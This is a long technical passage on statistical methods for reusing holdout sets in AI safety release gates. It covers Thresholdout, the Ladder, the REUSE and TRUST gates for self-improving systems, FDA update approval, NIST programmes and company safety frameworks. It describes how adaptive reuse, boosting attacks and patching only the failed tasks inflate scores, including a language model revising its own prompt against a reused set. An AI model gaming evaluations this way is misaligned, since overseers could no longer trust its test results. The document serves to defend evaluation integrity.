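As long as a model does about as well on the holdout as on the training set, the developer learns only that the two averages are close. Only answers that expose overfitting use up the budget, so in theory the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout. The budget itself grows at most with the square of that size.

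The original experiment used 20,000 cases, half for training and half as the holdout. Each case had 10,000 attributes and a yes-or-no label, all random, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them in a simple vote. The final classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same holdout because the vote combined hundreds of small chance correlations, as in the boosting attack.

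With Thresholdout set to permit a gap of 4 points, the classifier did not overfit to the holdout. In a second version of the experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment used less noise than the proof requires. The proved guarantee needs far more data. To guarantee that an answer is within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability, their formula requires nearly two million holdout items, even with the permitted gap set to zero. With that many items, the budget would allow about six answers that expose overfitting.

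The permitted gap is also a problem at a release gate. Suppose the gate allows a failure rate of up to 1%, and a model fails on 0.2% of the training requests and 3% of the holdout requests. With a permitted gap of 4 points, Thresholdout would usually return the training rate of 0.2%, because the two rates differ by only 2.8 points. The model would then pass with three times the allowed failure rate. A gate with a 1% threshold needs a permitted gap well below one point.

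### Why noise limits overfitting

The noise in Thresholdout provides differential privacy, which computer scientists devised for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one item in its dataset changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1, the probability can increase by at most about 10.5%.

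This limits overfitting because replacing one holdout request with another from the same population barely changes the probability of any given set of answers, or of any given model that the developer builds from them. The model should therefore fail on a holdout request about as often as on a request that had no influence on it. On average, the failure rate on the holdout is within a factor of e^ε of the true rate. If the true rate is 1% and ε is 0.1, the observed rate averages at least 0.90%.

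Anything the developer computes from differentially private answers is also differentially private. The ε values of successive answers add up, even when each question depends on earlier answers. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, gives this second property as the reason differential privacy suits adaptive work better than other measures of stability.

The noise can be large compared with a safety threshold. To release one failure rate on 2,000 requests at ε = 0.1, the developer has to add noise with an average size of 0.5 percentage points. To release 20 failure rates with the same total ε, the noise on each has to average 10 percentage points. When the number of answers, k, is larger, a sharper calculation shows that the noise only needs to grow roughly with √k, so the data required for adaptive queries can also be held to growth of about √k.

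### Short feedback and the Ladder

Noise is unnecessary if the feedback is short enough for a union bound to cover every next step it could lead to. Differential privacy allows feedback of any length but forbids even a single bit that reveals everything that matters about one item. Dwork and colleagues define a measure called max-information that covers both methods and adds up over successive steps, so a developer can combine them.

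The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions, keeps feedback short by reporting only clear improvements:

1. Compute the new model's error rate on the hidden items.
2. If it is lower than the best published rate by more than a step η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

Since an error rate can't fall below zero, there can be only about 1/η improvements of at least η. A list of when each improvement occurred and the new error rate captures all the feedback, and takes roughly (1/η) × log(4k/η) bits for k submissions. This total grows only logarithmically with k, so the thousandth submission adds very little to it.

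A larger step shortens the feedback but makes the published value less precise. With the best step size, the error after k submissions scored on n test items is at most proportional to about (log k/n)^(1/3). Halving this bound therefore takes about eight times as much data. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, the proof guarantees only that the published value is within about 16 percentage points of the truth.

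The Ladder does better in practice than this worst case suggests. It kept the bias small under the boosting attack. Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets its step size with a significance test, using real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality. Its ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder preserves a sound ranking but provides little evidence of how well it prevents overfitting.

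Hardt suggests the Ladder for internal benchmarks that a company uses to test improvements before deploying them. The Ladder is less suited to the final decision on whether to release a model, because it gives no score to a model that falls just short of the previous best. The developer may want to release such a model because it is cheaper to run or refuses fewer harmless requests.

### Several criteria

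A safety test often covers several kinds of harm, and the best model then depends on how much weight each kind gets. Suppose three models fail on the following shares of requests in two categories:

| Model | First category | Second category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If the developer submits them in this order, a Ladder based on the average publishes results for A and B only. But C is the best model so far for anyone who cares mainly about the second category. A leaderboard that supports every weighting has to publish all three, so it reveals more about the test items.

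Allouah and Duchi propose the Frontier Ladder for this case. It keeps a model's results only if they clearly improve on the best so far under some permitted weighting, and it adds noise for differential privacy. The number of releases depends on what they call frontier capacity, the largest number of models that can each become the best by a given margin under some weighting.

With a fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed for k submissions grows with log k, as it does for k models chosen in advance. It rises exponentially with the number of criteria, and at about log k criteria it reaches √k, the number needed to answer arbitrary adaptive queries. These are worst-case results for a fixed accuracy. For 1,000 submissions, log k is about 7, but the theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't show whether seven categories of harm are too many.

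Fixing one weighting of the categories in advance avoids the √k factor, because the test then counts as having a single criterion, however many categories go into the total. A developer that needs every category to pass can likewise release one overall verdict instead of a separate verdict for each category. Hiding the scores and naming only the best model doesn't avoid the √k factor.

### Releasing only a pass or a fail

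A stricter gate releases only its decision. Suppose the developer in the running example tests up to 50 versions in turn on the same holdout, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass. Every version before the last has failed, so the developer sees only fails before choosing each new version, whatever the holdout items are. The 50 versions can therefore be treated as fixed in advance, and 688 clean requests are enough, the same number as for 50 fixed checkpoints.

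If the developer keeps testing after a pass, the next version can depend on which earlier versions passed, so the correction has to cover every possible sequence of passes and failures. The table applies the union bound to the exact zero-failure test, with a total false-pass risk of 5% over 50 tests.

| What the developer learns | Possible versions to cover | Clean requests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
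|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 50 | 688 | 50% |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the fifth pass | 2,369,935 | 1,759 | 17% |
| Pass or fail, with no limit on passes | about 10¹⁵ | 3,747 | 2% |
| Number of failures in every test | over 10²³⁰ | about 53,000 | almost zero |

The number of possible versions is enormous, but the number of requests grows only with its logarithm. The last column shows that a zero-failure rule becomes impractical for long tests. In the second row, the developer could instead use about 3,000 requests and allow five failures. This rule keeps the false-pass risk below 5%, and a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time.

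A good model can still fail because this particular holdout contains too many requests that it handles badly. Later versions with the same weaknesses will fail too, and the developer can't find out which requests are responsible. The model might pass a test on new requests.

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, give a general bound for systems that repeatedly revise themselves. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score measured on the reused set is within ε of its true value, where

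ε = √[(k_max ln(T + 1) + ln(2KmT/δ)) / (2n)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of independent test items in each category.
- T is the maximum number of decisions made with the set.
- k_max is the number of accepted updates after which new items replace the set.
- K is the number of categories.
- m is the maximum number of versions scored for each decision.
- δ is the permitted chance that any score is off by more than ε.

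For n = 2,000, T = 50, k_max = 5, K = m = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 8.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for a single use of the test set and 4.4 for 50 versions fixed in advance. Acceptances account for most of the increase. Allowing ten acceptances instead of five raises the margin to 10.8 points, while doubling the number of decisions to 100 raises it only to 8.9. Rejections add little to the margin because the bound counts only the possible patterns of acceptances, which number at most (T + 1)^k_max.

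This bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, so it is very loose when failures are rare. With no failures in 2,000 requests, it would show only that the failure rate is below 8.3%. A developer with a 1% threshold should instead apply the same counting argument to the exact binomial test, as in the table above.

### Gates for self-improving systems

Sun and colleagues use the same counting argument in REUSE, a gate that compares each proposed change with the current system. It uses only the items on which the two give different results and tests whether the new version does better on significantly more than half of them. The error probability allowed for each comparison shrinks as the numbers of rounds and accepted changes grow, because there are more possible histories.

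The researchers ran an experiment 30 times with a program that classifies forest cover, and in each run the gate reused 2,000 examples for 200 rounds.

| Gate | False acceptances in 30 runs | Accepted changes per run | Final improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best-scoring change | 75 | 13.0 | 7.04 |
| Test each change at the 5% level | 4 | 6.4 | 6.45 |
| Split 5% evenly over all comparisons | 0 | 1.3 | 2.35 |
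| REUSE | 0 | 3.2 | 7.02 |

Even a simple significance test removed most of the false acceptances. The even split doesn't correct for adaptive reuse and still made no false acceptances, so the experiment doesn't show that this correction prevented errors. REUSE's advantage over the even split was greater improvement (7.19 versus 6.90 points with 10,000 examples), probably because it uses more of its budget in the first rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

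Hamm and Zhang found that enlarging a reused test set reduced its bias more than hiding the items from the model did. In their experiment, a language model revised a system prompt for 100 rounds, and a simple rule kept any revision that scored higher on the reused set. With ten items in each of six categories, the set overstated the final gain by 6.8 points when the model could see the items and by 4.6 points when it couldn't. With 40 items per category, it overstated the gain by about one point in both cases.

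They also studied an error that can occur even with perfect measurement. If a gate lets each update lower the score in any category by up to 5 points from the current version, ten accepted updates could lower one category by 50 points. In 13 of 30 runs with gates that checked only the average, some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level during the run, though none was still that low at the end. Comparing each version with the starting level, or setting a fixed policy threshold for each category, prevents this build-up.

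### TRUST

TRUST, Gao and colleagues' gate for self-improving agents, lets the system that proposes updates use earlier validation results. The gate requires stronger evidence on items it has used before.

In each round, TRUST draws tasks from a fixed pool and runs the current and proposed versions on each. It converts the difference in their scores, D, to Y = (1 + D)/2, so a tie gives 0.5. It then bets that Y will exceed a boundary on average, and accepts the update if the resulting e-value is large enough. The boundary for each draw is

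(1 − ε)/2 + ζβ

Here ε is the loss in performance that the user will tolerate, ζ is the chance that the next task has appeared in an earlier test, and β is an assumed limit on how much reuse can inflate the average of Y. In the first round, ζ is zero and there is no correction. Once the gate has used every task in the pool, ζ is 1 and the full correction applies. With β at 0.02, the new version then has to do 4 points better than it would have to on fresh tasks.

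In experiments, 2.78% of the updates that TRUST accepted were inferior, compared with nearly half of those accepted by the rule that keeps any update with a higher score. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the gates tested, at 24.84 points.

However, the guarantee depends on the real bias staying below β, and the procedure does not enforce this. Suppose the current version fails on 10% of the pool, and an engineer patches exactly those tasks. The new version appears 10 points better even if its true performance is unchanged, while a β of 0.02 allows for only 4 points of bias. REUSE and the bound in Hamm and Zhang do not assume a limit on the bias, but they require that the system proposing updates see only the gate's decisions.

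### Updating medical algorithms

Regulators of medical software face the same problem. A manufacturer may want to retrain an approved algorithm every few months, but new patient data with reliable diagnoses are expensive. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied how to approve such updates with one test set. Four of the six researchers worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was considering how to let manufacturers update their software safely. Two of the four had already co-written a warning about overfitting to a fixed test set, *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018).

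In Feng and colleagues' setup, the manufacturer learns only whether each update was approved. With 15 updates there are 32,767 possible tests, one for each history of approvals and denials that could precede a test. Dividing the error budget equally among them wastes most of it on histories that are unlikely to occur. The procedure therefore recycles the budget by passing a test's error allowance to later tests when the update is approved. This is safe because the aim is to limit the chance of approving even one unacceptable update. A correct approval is not an error, and after a wrong one the procedure has already failed, so further mistakes don't raise the chance of failure.

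Their methods also use the similarity between successive models. In one version, the manufacturer specifies in advance exactly how it expects to update the algorithm, and the correction is smaller when the actual updates stay closer to that plan.

In the first simulation, the original model was the best possible, so every change was unacceptable. A simulated developer proposed 50 changes, tested each on the same 100 cases at the 10% level, and kept changing the model in any direction that had passed. Without a correction, at least one worse model passed 75% of the time. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, appeared to rise by at least 0.02 in the tests but actually fell by 0.025 on average. The corrected methods kept the chance of approving a worse model at or below 10%.

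The developer in that simulation saw only approvals and denials, so limiting feedback is not enough without correcting for the number of tests. The 75% figure does not isolate the effect of adaptive reuse, because 50 uncorrected tests at the 10% level would often approve a bad change even if the developer had chosen all the changes in advance.

A second simulation tested whether the methods approve good updates. With 800 test cases and 15 opportunities to update a steadily improving model, the equal split approved two updates on average, recycling approved 4.5, and the version with a specified plan approved 5.5. On real intensive-care data, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, the methods ranked in the same order but the differences were smaller.

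### Reuse or new items?

The simplest remedy is to test each version on new requests, which also lets the developer read every failure once a test is over. If the 5% risk is divided equally among 50 versions, each version must handle 688 new requests without a failure, so testing all 50 takes 34,400. Reusing one set takes 688 requests if the developer sees only pass or fail and stops at the first pass. If the developer sees the number of failures each time, the reused set needs about 53,000 requests under the worst-case correction, which is more than using new requests for every test.

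| Method | What the developer receives | Data needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items for each version | Full results after each test | Grows in proportion to the number of versions | Cost of collection |
| Pass or fail only | One decision per version | Grows with the logarithm of the number of possible histories | No information about failures |
| Ladder | Clear new records | Grows with log k | No score for most versions |
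| Frontier Ladder | Clear records under any permitted weighting | Grows with log k, rising to √k with many criteria | Unknown constants |
| Thresholdout | Training averages, or noisy holdout averages | Grows with about the square root of the number of answers that expose overfitting | Very large minimum size |
| TRUST | Validation results from earlier rounds | Depends on the assumed bias, β | The assumption may be false |

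For a developer who expects to test only two versions, new items are usually the better choice. Each version needs 368 clean requests, so a second set requires 368 more than reusing the first, but it lets the developer study the first version's failures. Reuse becomes attractive when there are dozens of versions, or when each item needs an expert's time. Feng and colleagues point out that methods based on differential privacy often need test sets too large for medical use, so pass-or-fail feedback is more practical for small sets.

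A developer can also reuse a test set for a while and then replace it. Hamm and Zhang replace the set after a fixed number of acceptances. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a gate that requires new reference data after every adopted update, so the amount of data it needs rises with the number of adoptions.

### Assumptions that developers may break

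The guarantee no longer holds once an engineer reads the failed requests, because the pass-or-fail calculation is valid only if the next version depends on the holdout solely through earlier decisions.

Smaller leaks are easier to overlook. If someone running the tests mentions that a version "only just missed", each test has three possible results instead of two. With no limit on passes, each further test then requires 109 more clean requests instead of 69. People can learn even more from logs, error messages and scores by category.

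The count of tests has to include every test whose result could affect the next version, no matter who ran it. If two teams each test 25 versions on the same holdout and discuss the results, they have used it 50 times. A project that starts from an older model also inherits whatever that model's developers learned from the holdout.

All these calculations also assume that the holdout was independent of the model at the start. Contamination biases even the first test, and limiting later feedback doesn't remove that bias.

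Finally, a developer has to stop when the budget runs out. If a team planned for 50 tests, the error calculation doesn't cover a 51st, however promising the new version is. The team could have avoided this limit by using a budget with no fixed end from the start, such as the one in REUSE, which leaves an ever smaller allowance for each later test.

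## How to keep evaluation data separate

The developer in the running example commissions 1,800 requests for malicious software, each written separately, and wants to allow itself two attempts at the gate. The following procedure keeps the total risk of a false pass within 5%:

1. Agree on the threshold, the error limit and the number of attempts.
2. Put near-copies in the same group, and divide the groups at random into development, calibration and holdout data.
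3. Give the holdout to someone who does not work on the model.
4. Build and debug the system and its grader on the development set.
5. Compute the classifier's cut-off from the calibration set.
6. Freeze everything that affects the result, and register the decision rule.
7. Run the holdout once and apply the rule.
8. Record the look, whatever the result.
9. After a failure, repair the model and test it on requests that nobody has run.

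### Dividing the requests

The developer should choose the size of the holdout first, because no model can pass a test that is too small. If each attempt gets half of the 5% error limit and allows one failure, each attempt needs at least 555 requests.

| Part | Requests | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 509 | Tuning, debugging and checking the grader |
| Calibration set | 181 | Setting the classifier's cut-off, here at the fifth-lowest score |
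| First holdout | 555 | First attempt, with one failure allowed |
| Second holdout | 555 | Sealed unless the first attempt fails |

A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the first attempt 89% of the time. A model at 0.5% passes the first attempt 23% of the time, and passes at least one of the two attempts 41% of the time if nobody changes it in between. Putting all 1,110 holdout requests into one test with five failures allowed would raise the second model's chance of passing from 41% to 52%, but it would leave no requests for testing a repaired version.

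A calibration mistake can't invalidate the gate, because the holdout tests the classifier and the model together. The mistake can still make the system fail, or make it block more harmless requests than necessary.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests other proportions for measuring a model's capabilities. Its guide sets aside two to five items to explore by hand and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. With a pool of 1,000 requests, this would leave 200 to 300 for the final test. Only the top of that range would be enough for a 1% threshold, which requires at least 299.

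### Keeping near-copies together

Splitting the requests one at a time can put different wordings of the same request in both the development set and the holdout. If the 1,800 requests were really 180 requests in ten wordings each, about 95% of the holdout requests would have another wording in the development set. A model trained to refuse the development requests might then refuse their other wordings too, leaving only about 28 of the 555 holdout requests able to reveal a failure. If that model failed on 2% of unfamiliar requests, it would pass about nine times in ten, compared with about once in 6,000 tests if the 555 requests were unrelated.

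The developer therefore needs to put each group of related examples entirely in one dataset. A template should stay with everything generated from it, a request with its translations, and a message with the rest of its conversation. Requests based on the same source, such as one forum thread, should also stay together.

Authors are harder to handle. An expert who writes 200 requests tends to repeat ideas and phrasing, so dividing that expert's work between the sets gives the model practice in the expert's style. Assigning each author to one set prevents this, but a holdout of 555 requests written by three people is still much less informative than 555 independent requests. It is better to recruit many authors who each write a few requests. Few developers will find 555 authors for a holdout, so in practice the 5% limit also depends on the assumption that one author's requests don't tend to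 fail together.

After the split, whoever keeps the holdout should search the development set for near-copies of holdout items that the grouping missed, and delete them. Deleting the holdout items instead would change the population the test represents, because common kinds of request are the most likely to have near-copies.

Published benchmarks are a poor source of holdout requests because the model may have trained on them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) advises benchmark builders to acknowledge the limitations of reusing datasets and to prepare for contamination.

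### Freezing the system and registering the rule

The result depends on more than the model's weights, so the developer also has to freeze the system prompt, the classifier and its cut-off, the sampling settings, the grader's instructions, and the rules for dropping or rerunning requests. The International Network recommends recording the model version, the company that hosts it, the exact version of the test code, and all the settings. It warns that companies can host the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which can change what the model can do. The developer should test the version that users will get.

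To preregister a test is to commit to its design and objectives before collecting any results. The International Network describes evaluators who review and approve both the planned experiments and a draft of the final report before they start setting up the model. In the running example, the entry might read:

- **Population:** requests in English for working malicious software, from the commissioned authors.
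- **Failure:** an answer that gives the requested help, in the judgment of two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements.
- **Rule:** the model passes if it fails on at most one of 555 requests.
- **Missing answers:** rerun the request once, then count it as a failure.
- **After a pass:** release this version with these safeguards.
- **After a failure:** repair the model and make one more attempt, on the second holdout.
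- **After a second failure:** no more attempts for this release.

A developer who can't accept the last line should plan from the start for an open-ended series of attempts, with an error allowance that shrinks each time.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that people should agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation, because disputes at the final assessment are far more damaging. They also ask whether the result will determine the decision by itself or go to experts for analysis. If experts can overrule the result, the entry should say who they are and on what grounds they may do so, because the 5% limit would no longer hold if they could overrule any failure.

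The developer should leave a dated copy of the entry with someone outside the project, so that any later change to the rule, such as the new threshold for AusClinBench, is easy to spot.

### Running the test once

The team should rehearse the whole test on development requests, including the grading and the final calculation, before anyone opens the holdout. The International Network recommends small trial runs to catch faults before a full run. Running a trial on even five holdout requests would count as looking at the holdout.

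A set of 555 answers is small enough for people to grade in full. At three minutes an answer, this takes one reviewer about 28 hours, and the developer doesn't have to correct for an automated grader's errors. The reviewers shouldn't know how many failures the gate allows or how many their colleagues have found.

A log records every release of a result, with the date, the version tested, the requests used, what the team learned and who learned it. The International Network also suggests labelling each run as debugging, development or final test. The software that stores the holdout should write these entries automatically, since people forget informal checks or don't think of them as tests.

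The log lets a reader check the error budget, and see whether a clean test was the first attempt or the fifth.

A reader needs to know who could see the evaluation prompts and how many earlier versions of the model had run on them. A label such as "held-out", which Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 used, doesn't supply this information.

### After a failure

Fixing the model and retesting it on the same requests is adaptive reuse. If engineers fix the model's behavior only on the requests it failed, it will almost certainly pass the retest, even if its true failure rate has barely changed.

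The engineers might make a broader repair, such as training on paraphrases of the failed requests or adding a rule against a technique that several of those requests share. This may well lower the true failure rate, but the old requests can't measure by how much, because the engineers designed the repair around them. Even if the team learns only that the model failed, a retest on the same requests is another look at the data and needs the correction for pass-or-fail feedback.

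Used requests should move to the development set, where engineers can study every answer. They also make a good regression test, which checks that later versions haven't brought back old faults. Failing that test is a reason to delay the next attempt at the gate, but passing it isn't evidence that a version meets the gate's threshold.

Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The measure that describes this cycle doesn't require new test items, so evaluators have to take that precaution themselves.

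A holdout can also lose its value without a failed test. The developer should retire it when:

- someone who works on the model has read the requests
- the attempts have used up the error limit
- the requests have gone through a service that may have kept them
- someone has published the answers or the results for individual requests
- users' requests have changed so much that the set no longer represents them.

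When a developer replaces part of a holdout, only the new requests count towards a fresh test. Replacing 300 of the 555 requests provides just enough for the zero-failure rule at the 5% level.

New requests should be written by the same kinds of authors, following the same instructions, so that they are about as hard as the old ones. Requests set aside at random from the original pool meet this condition, but they become outdated as attackers find new methods. A developer that tests models over several years will eventually have to write new requests and accept that scores from different years aren't strictly comparable.

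### Who should hold the data

| Holder | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The development team | Cheap and quick | Engineers can read the requests whenever a test goes badly |
| A separate internal team | Can restrict access and log every run | Shares managers and deadlines with the developers |
| An outside evaluator | Has less at stake in the release | Often has to send the requests to the developer's servers |
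| A public body | Can test all developers by the same rules and publish every result | May be slow, and may not test what the developer's gate requires |

A separate internal team is a reasonable choice for routine updates. It protects statistical validity as well as an outsider would if nobody can pressure it into giving hints. But people outside the company cannot verify that, so a release with serious risks needs an outside evaluator or a public body.

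An outside evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own interface shows the developer every request. Companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice agree not to store or analyse the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. Because this commitment covers storage, a company can break it through routine record-keeping even if nobody reads the records. Covering outputs is also useful because people can often infer the question from the answer.

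The Code is voluntary, and evaluators can't see what a company's servers keep. Requests for malicious software are especially likely to be kept, since a company that stores suspicious traffic to detect abuse would store most of them. An evaluator should ask for an account exempt from such storage and get the exemption in writing.

Outside testing also takes time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, from design to analysis. A developer that wants the option of a second attempt has to allow time for it in the release schedule.

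### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

If a developer sends its model to the evaluator, the evaluator can test it without showing the developer any requests. NIST launched a programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Organisations supply unpublished data, developers submit models, and NIST, as a neutral host, tests the models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

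According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, anyone who accepts the evaluation plan and a participation agreement can take part. NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. The data supplier still knows the test items, so keeping them secret depends on the supplier as well as on NIST.

The first three tests use images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Quantum Dot Control* (2026) dates the quantum-dot images to April 2026. Only one model, an unnamed example, had published results by August 2026. It came out in autumn 2025, so its training data is unlikely to include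 those images.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives developers little feedback, only one score per test with a 95% interval. In the quantum-dot test, a model estimates the probability that an image shows no dot, one dot or two, and lower scores are better. The example model scored 0.27, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.30. Giving each option a probability of one third would score at most 0.22, so developers can tell that the model did worse than a program that ignored the images, but not which images the model got wrong.

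NIST publishes the results of every submitted system and names the organisation behind it. A developer therefore can't test many private variants and reveal only the best, as some could on Chatbot Arena. Outsiders can also count how many times each organisation has tested a system on the held-out data.

The road map and the public rules set no limit on repeat submissions, although the participation agreement may add conditions. A limit would be useful because NIST reports the genetics score to four decimal places, about a hundred times finer than the rounding needed to weaken a boosting attack on 10,000 items. The queue and the public record make thousands of submissions impractical, but a developer could still use a dozen to tune a model.

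AITE can't yet be used for the gate in the running example, because none of its tests involves harmful requests. NIST also warns that results on the current tasks may not carry over to new data and tasks. It plans to add more tests in four phases, starting with a very limited number.

### NIST AI 800-2

NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. By early December, NIST's AI centre had not listed a final version among its announcements, though the list also omits the draft. The centre's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027 and covers a separate subject, how much AI improves people's ability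 to carry out tasks.

The International Network's guide builds on AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for more detail on tuning a test. The guide itself says that evaluators should tune prompts and settings on one set of items, report results on a separate held-out set, and not look at the held-out items while tuning. It calls breaking this rule "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in measuring what models can do.

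Other advice in the draft conflicts with keeping items private. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft includes advice to consider reporting results for individual items and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers support this because transcripts reveal failures that an overall score does not show, such as customer-service agents that charge or refund the wrong amount. But a transcript normally contains the test item, so the item can no longer serve as holdout data once the transcript is published. Evaluators can satisfy both aims by releasing transcripts after the last test that uses those items.

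### The costs of a sealed holdout

If an expert needs half an hour to write and check each request, the two holdouts take 555 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work. The developer can use fewer requests per evaluation by running them in random order and stopping at the second failure, since the model can then no longer pass. A model that fails on 2% of requests reaches its second failure after about 100 requests on average. The remaining 455 or so are unused and can go into the next holdout. Language models can save more expert time by writing many of the development requests, which don't have to represent the population as closely.

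Exposing holdout requests through a model's interface does the most harm when an evaluator wants to reuse them. If each holdout is used for only one decision, a leak after that decision does the developer little harm, as long as nobody later mistakes the leaked requests for new ones. The evaluator can also run the model on its own computers, but the developer then has to trust the evaluator to keep the model secure.

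Engineers can't read the holdout answers before the decision, which limits their debugging, but they can study failures in the development set instead. Because the split is random, a model that fails on 2% of holdout requests should fail on about ten of the 509 development requests, and the failures should be of similar kinds. After a failed attempt, engineers can also read the holdout answers.

Secrecy also hides mistakes in the test. Ghosh and colleagues point out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026) that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise or build on. FutureHouse could challenge the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam because it could read the questions. Outsiders can check only about a fifth of AusClinBench's questions, because the rest are private.

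The developer can publish the grading instructions, the registered rule and the log without revealing any requests. It can also let a vetted outsider inspect a random sample from the pool and then remove that sample from the test. If a tenth of the requests in the pool were faulty, for example harmless requests that a good model should answer, a sample of 50 would contain at least one faulty request 99% of the time. Once the developer retires the holdout, the same outsider can check all of it, including the grades.

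## Safety frameworks and the gap between test and deployment

The gate in the running example compares a failure rate with a numerical threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use safety frameworks to decide whether to hold back or pause their most capable models. These company policies list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one calls for. They describe most of their thresholds in words, and only a few could carry a finite-sample guarantee. Even that guarantee would cover only the population the test sampled, and a model can meet quite different users, tools and attackers after release.

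### Triggers and consequences

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for "meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical capability levels as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. The first two thresholds don't specify a test score, so somebody has to judge whether a result shows "significant" or "meaningful" help.

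The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice lets companies define their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and companies must justify them.

| Framework | Evidence | What follows when a model reaches a threshold | Uncertainty and data separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluations, safeguards and other evidence, weighed in a risk report | The company explains whether the benefits justify the risk, and must delay only in certain competitive situations | No sample size, confidence level or holdout rule |
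| OpenAI | Automated tests with preset scores, plus expert investigation | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": no further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Measured capability counts as a lower bound, with no confidence level or holdout rule |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests and expert assessment | A response plan, usually with added safeguards | A safety buffer of unstated size, with no confidence level or holdout rule |
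| EU Code | Evaluations and other information, compared with the company's own tiers | The company goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable, and otherwise adds safeguards and reassesses | A duty of rigour and a safety margin, with no fixed sample size or confidence level |

The Code comes closest to the conditions for a valid test. It requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is true of the setting tested), external validity (it carries over to real use) and reproducibility. A company that tuned its model on the test items would fall short on internal validity. Companies choose the size of their own safety margin, but it has to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that don't draw out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around.

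### Which thresholds could carry a guarantee

A finite-sample guarantee needs a population of cases, independent draws from it, and a number to compare with the result.

| What the company measures | Could a guarantee apply? |
|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests that get past a safeguard | Yes, for the population of requests tested |
| Score on an automated capability test | Yes for the score, but not for the wider capability it stands for |
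| How much a model helps novices with a dangerous task | Yes for the average effect in a randomised study, once someone puts a number on "significant" help |
| Speed of AI progress | No, because there is only one history to observe |
| Chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe | No, because there is no sample of such events to count |

OpenAI's framework has thresholds of the first two kinds. The company sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which could be a 1% failure rate, as in the running example. It also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated capability tests. Its biological tests, for instance, include questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. A confidence bound could show that a model answers fewer than, say, 40% of these questions correctly. It would not show whether a novice could make a weapon with that model, which OpenAI's Safety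 Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides by judgement.

Some numerical thresholds involve no set of cases to sample. One of Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with AI's own contribution plausibly accounting for much of the change. Progress compounds, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate makes it grow 81-fold. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company can estimate these rates and debate the error in its estimates, but the binomial calculation doesn't apply to a single trend.

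Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company may raise that threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This can be a sensible way to correct a threshold that was set too low, but the change is made after seeing the result, so an auditor would want a reason for it that doesn't depend on this particular model having crossed the threshold.

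### A pause in practice

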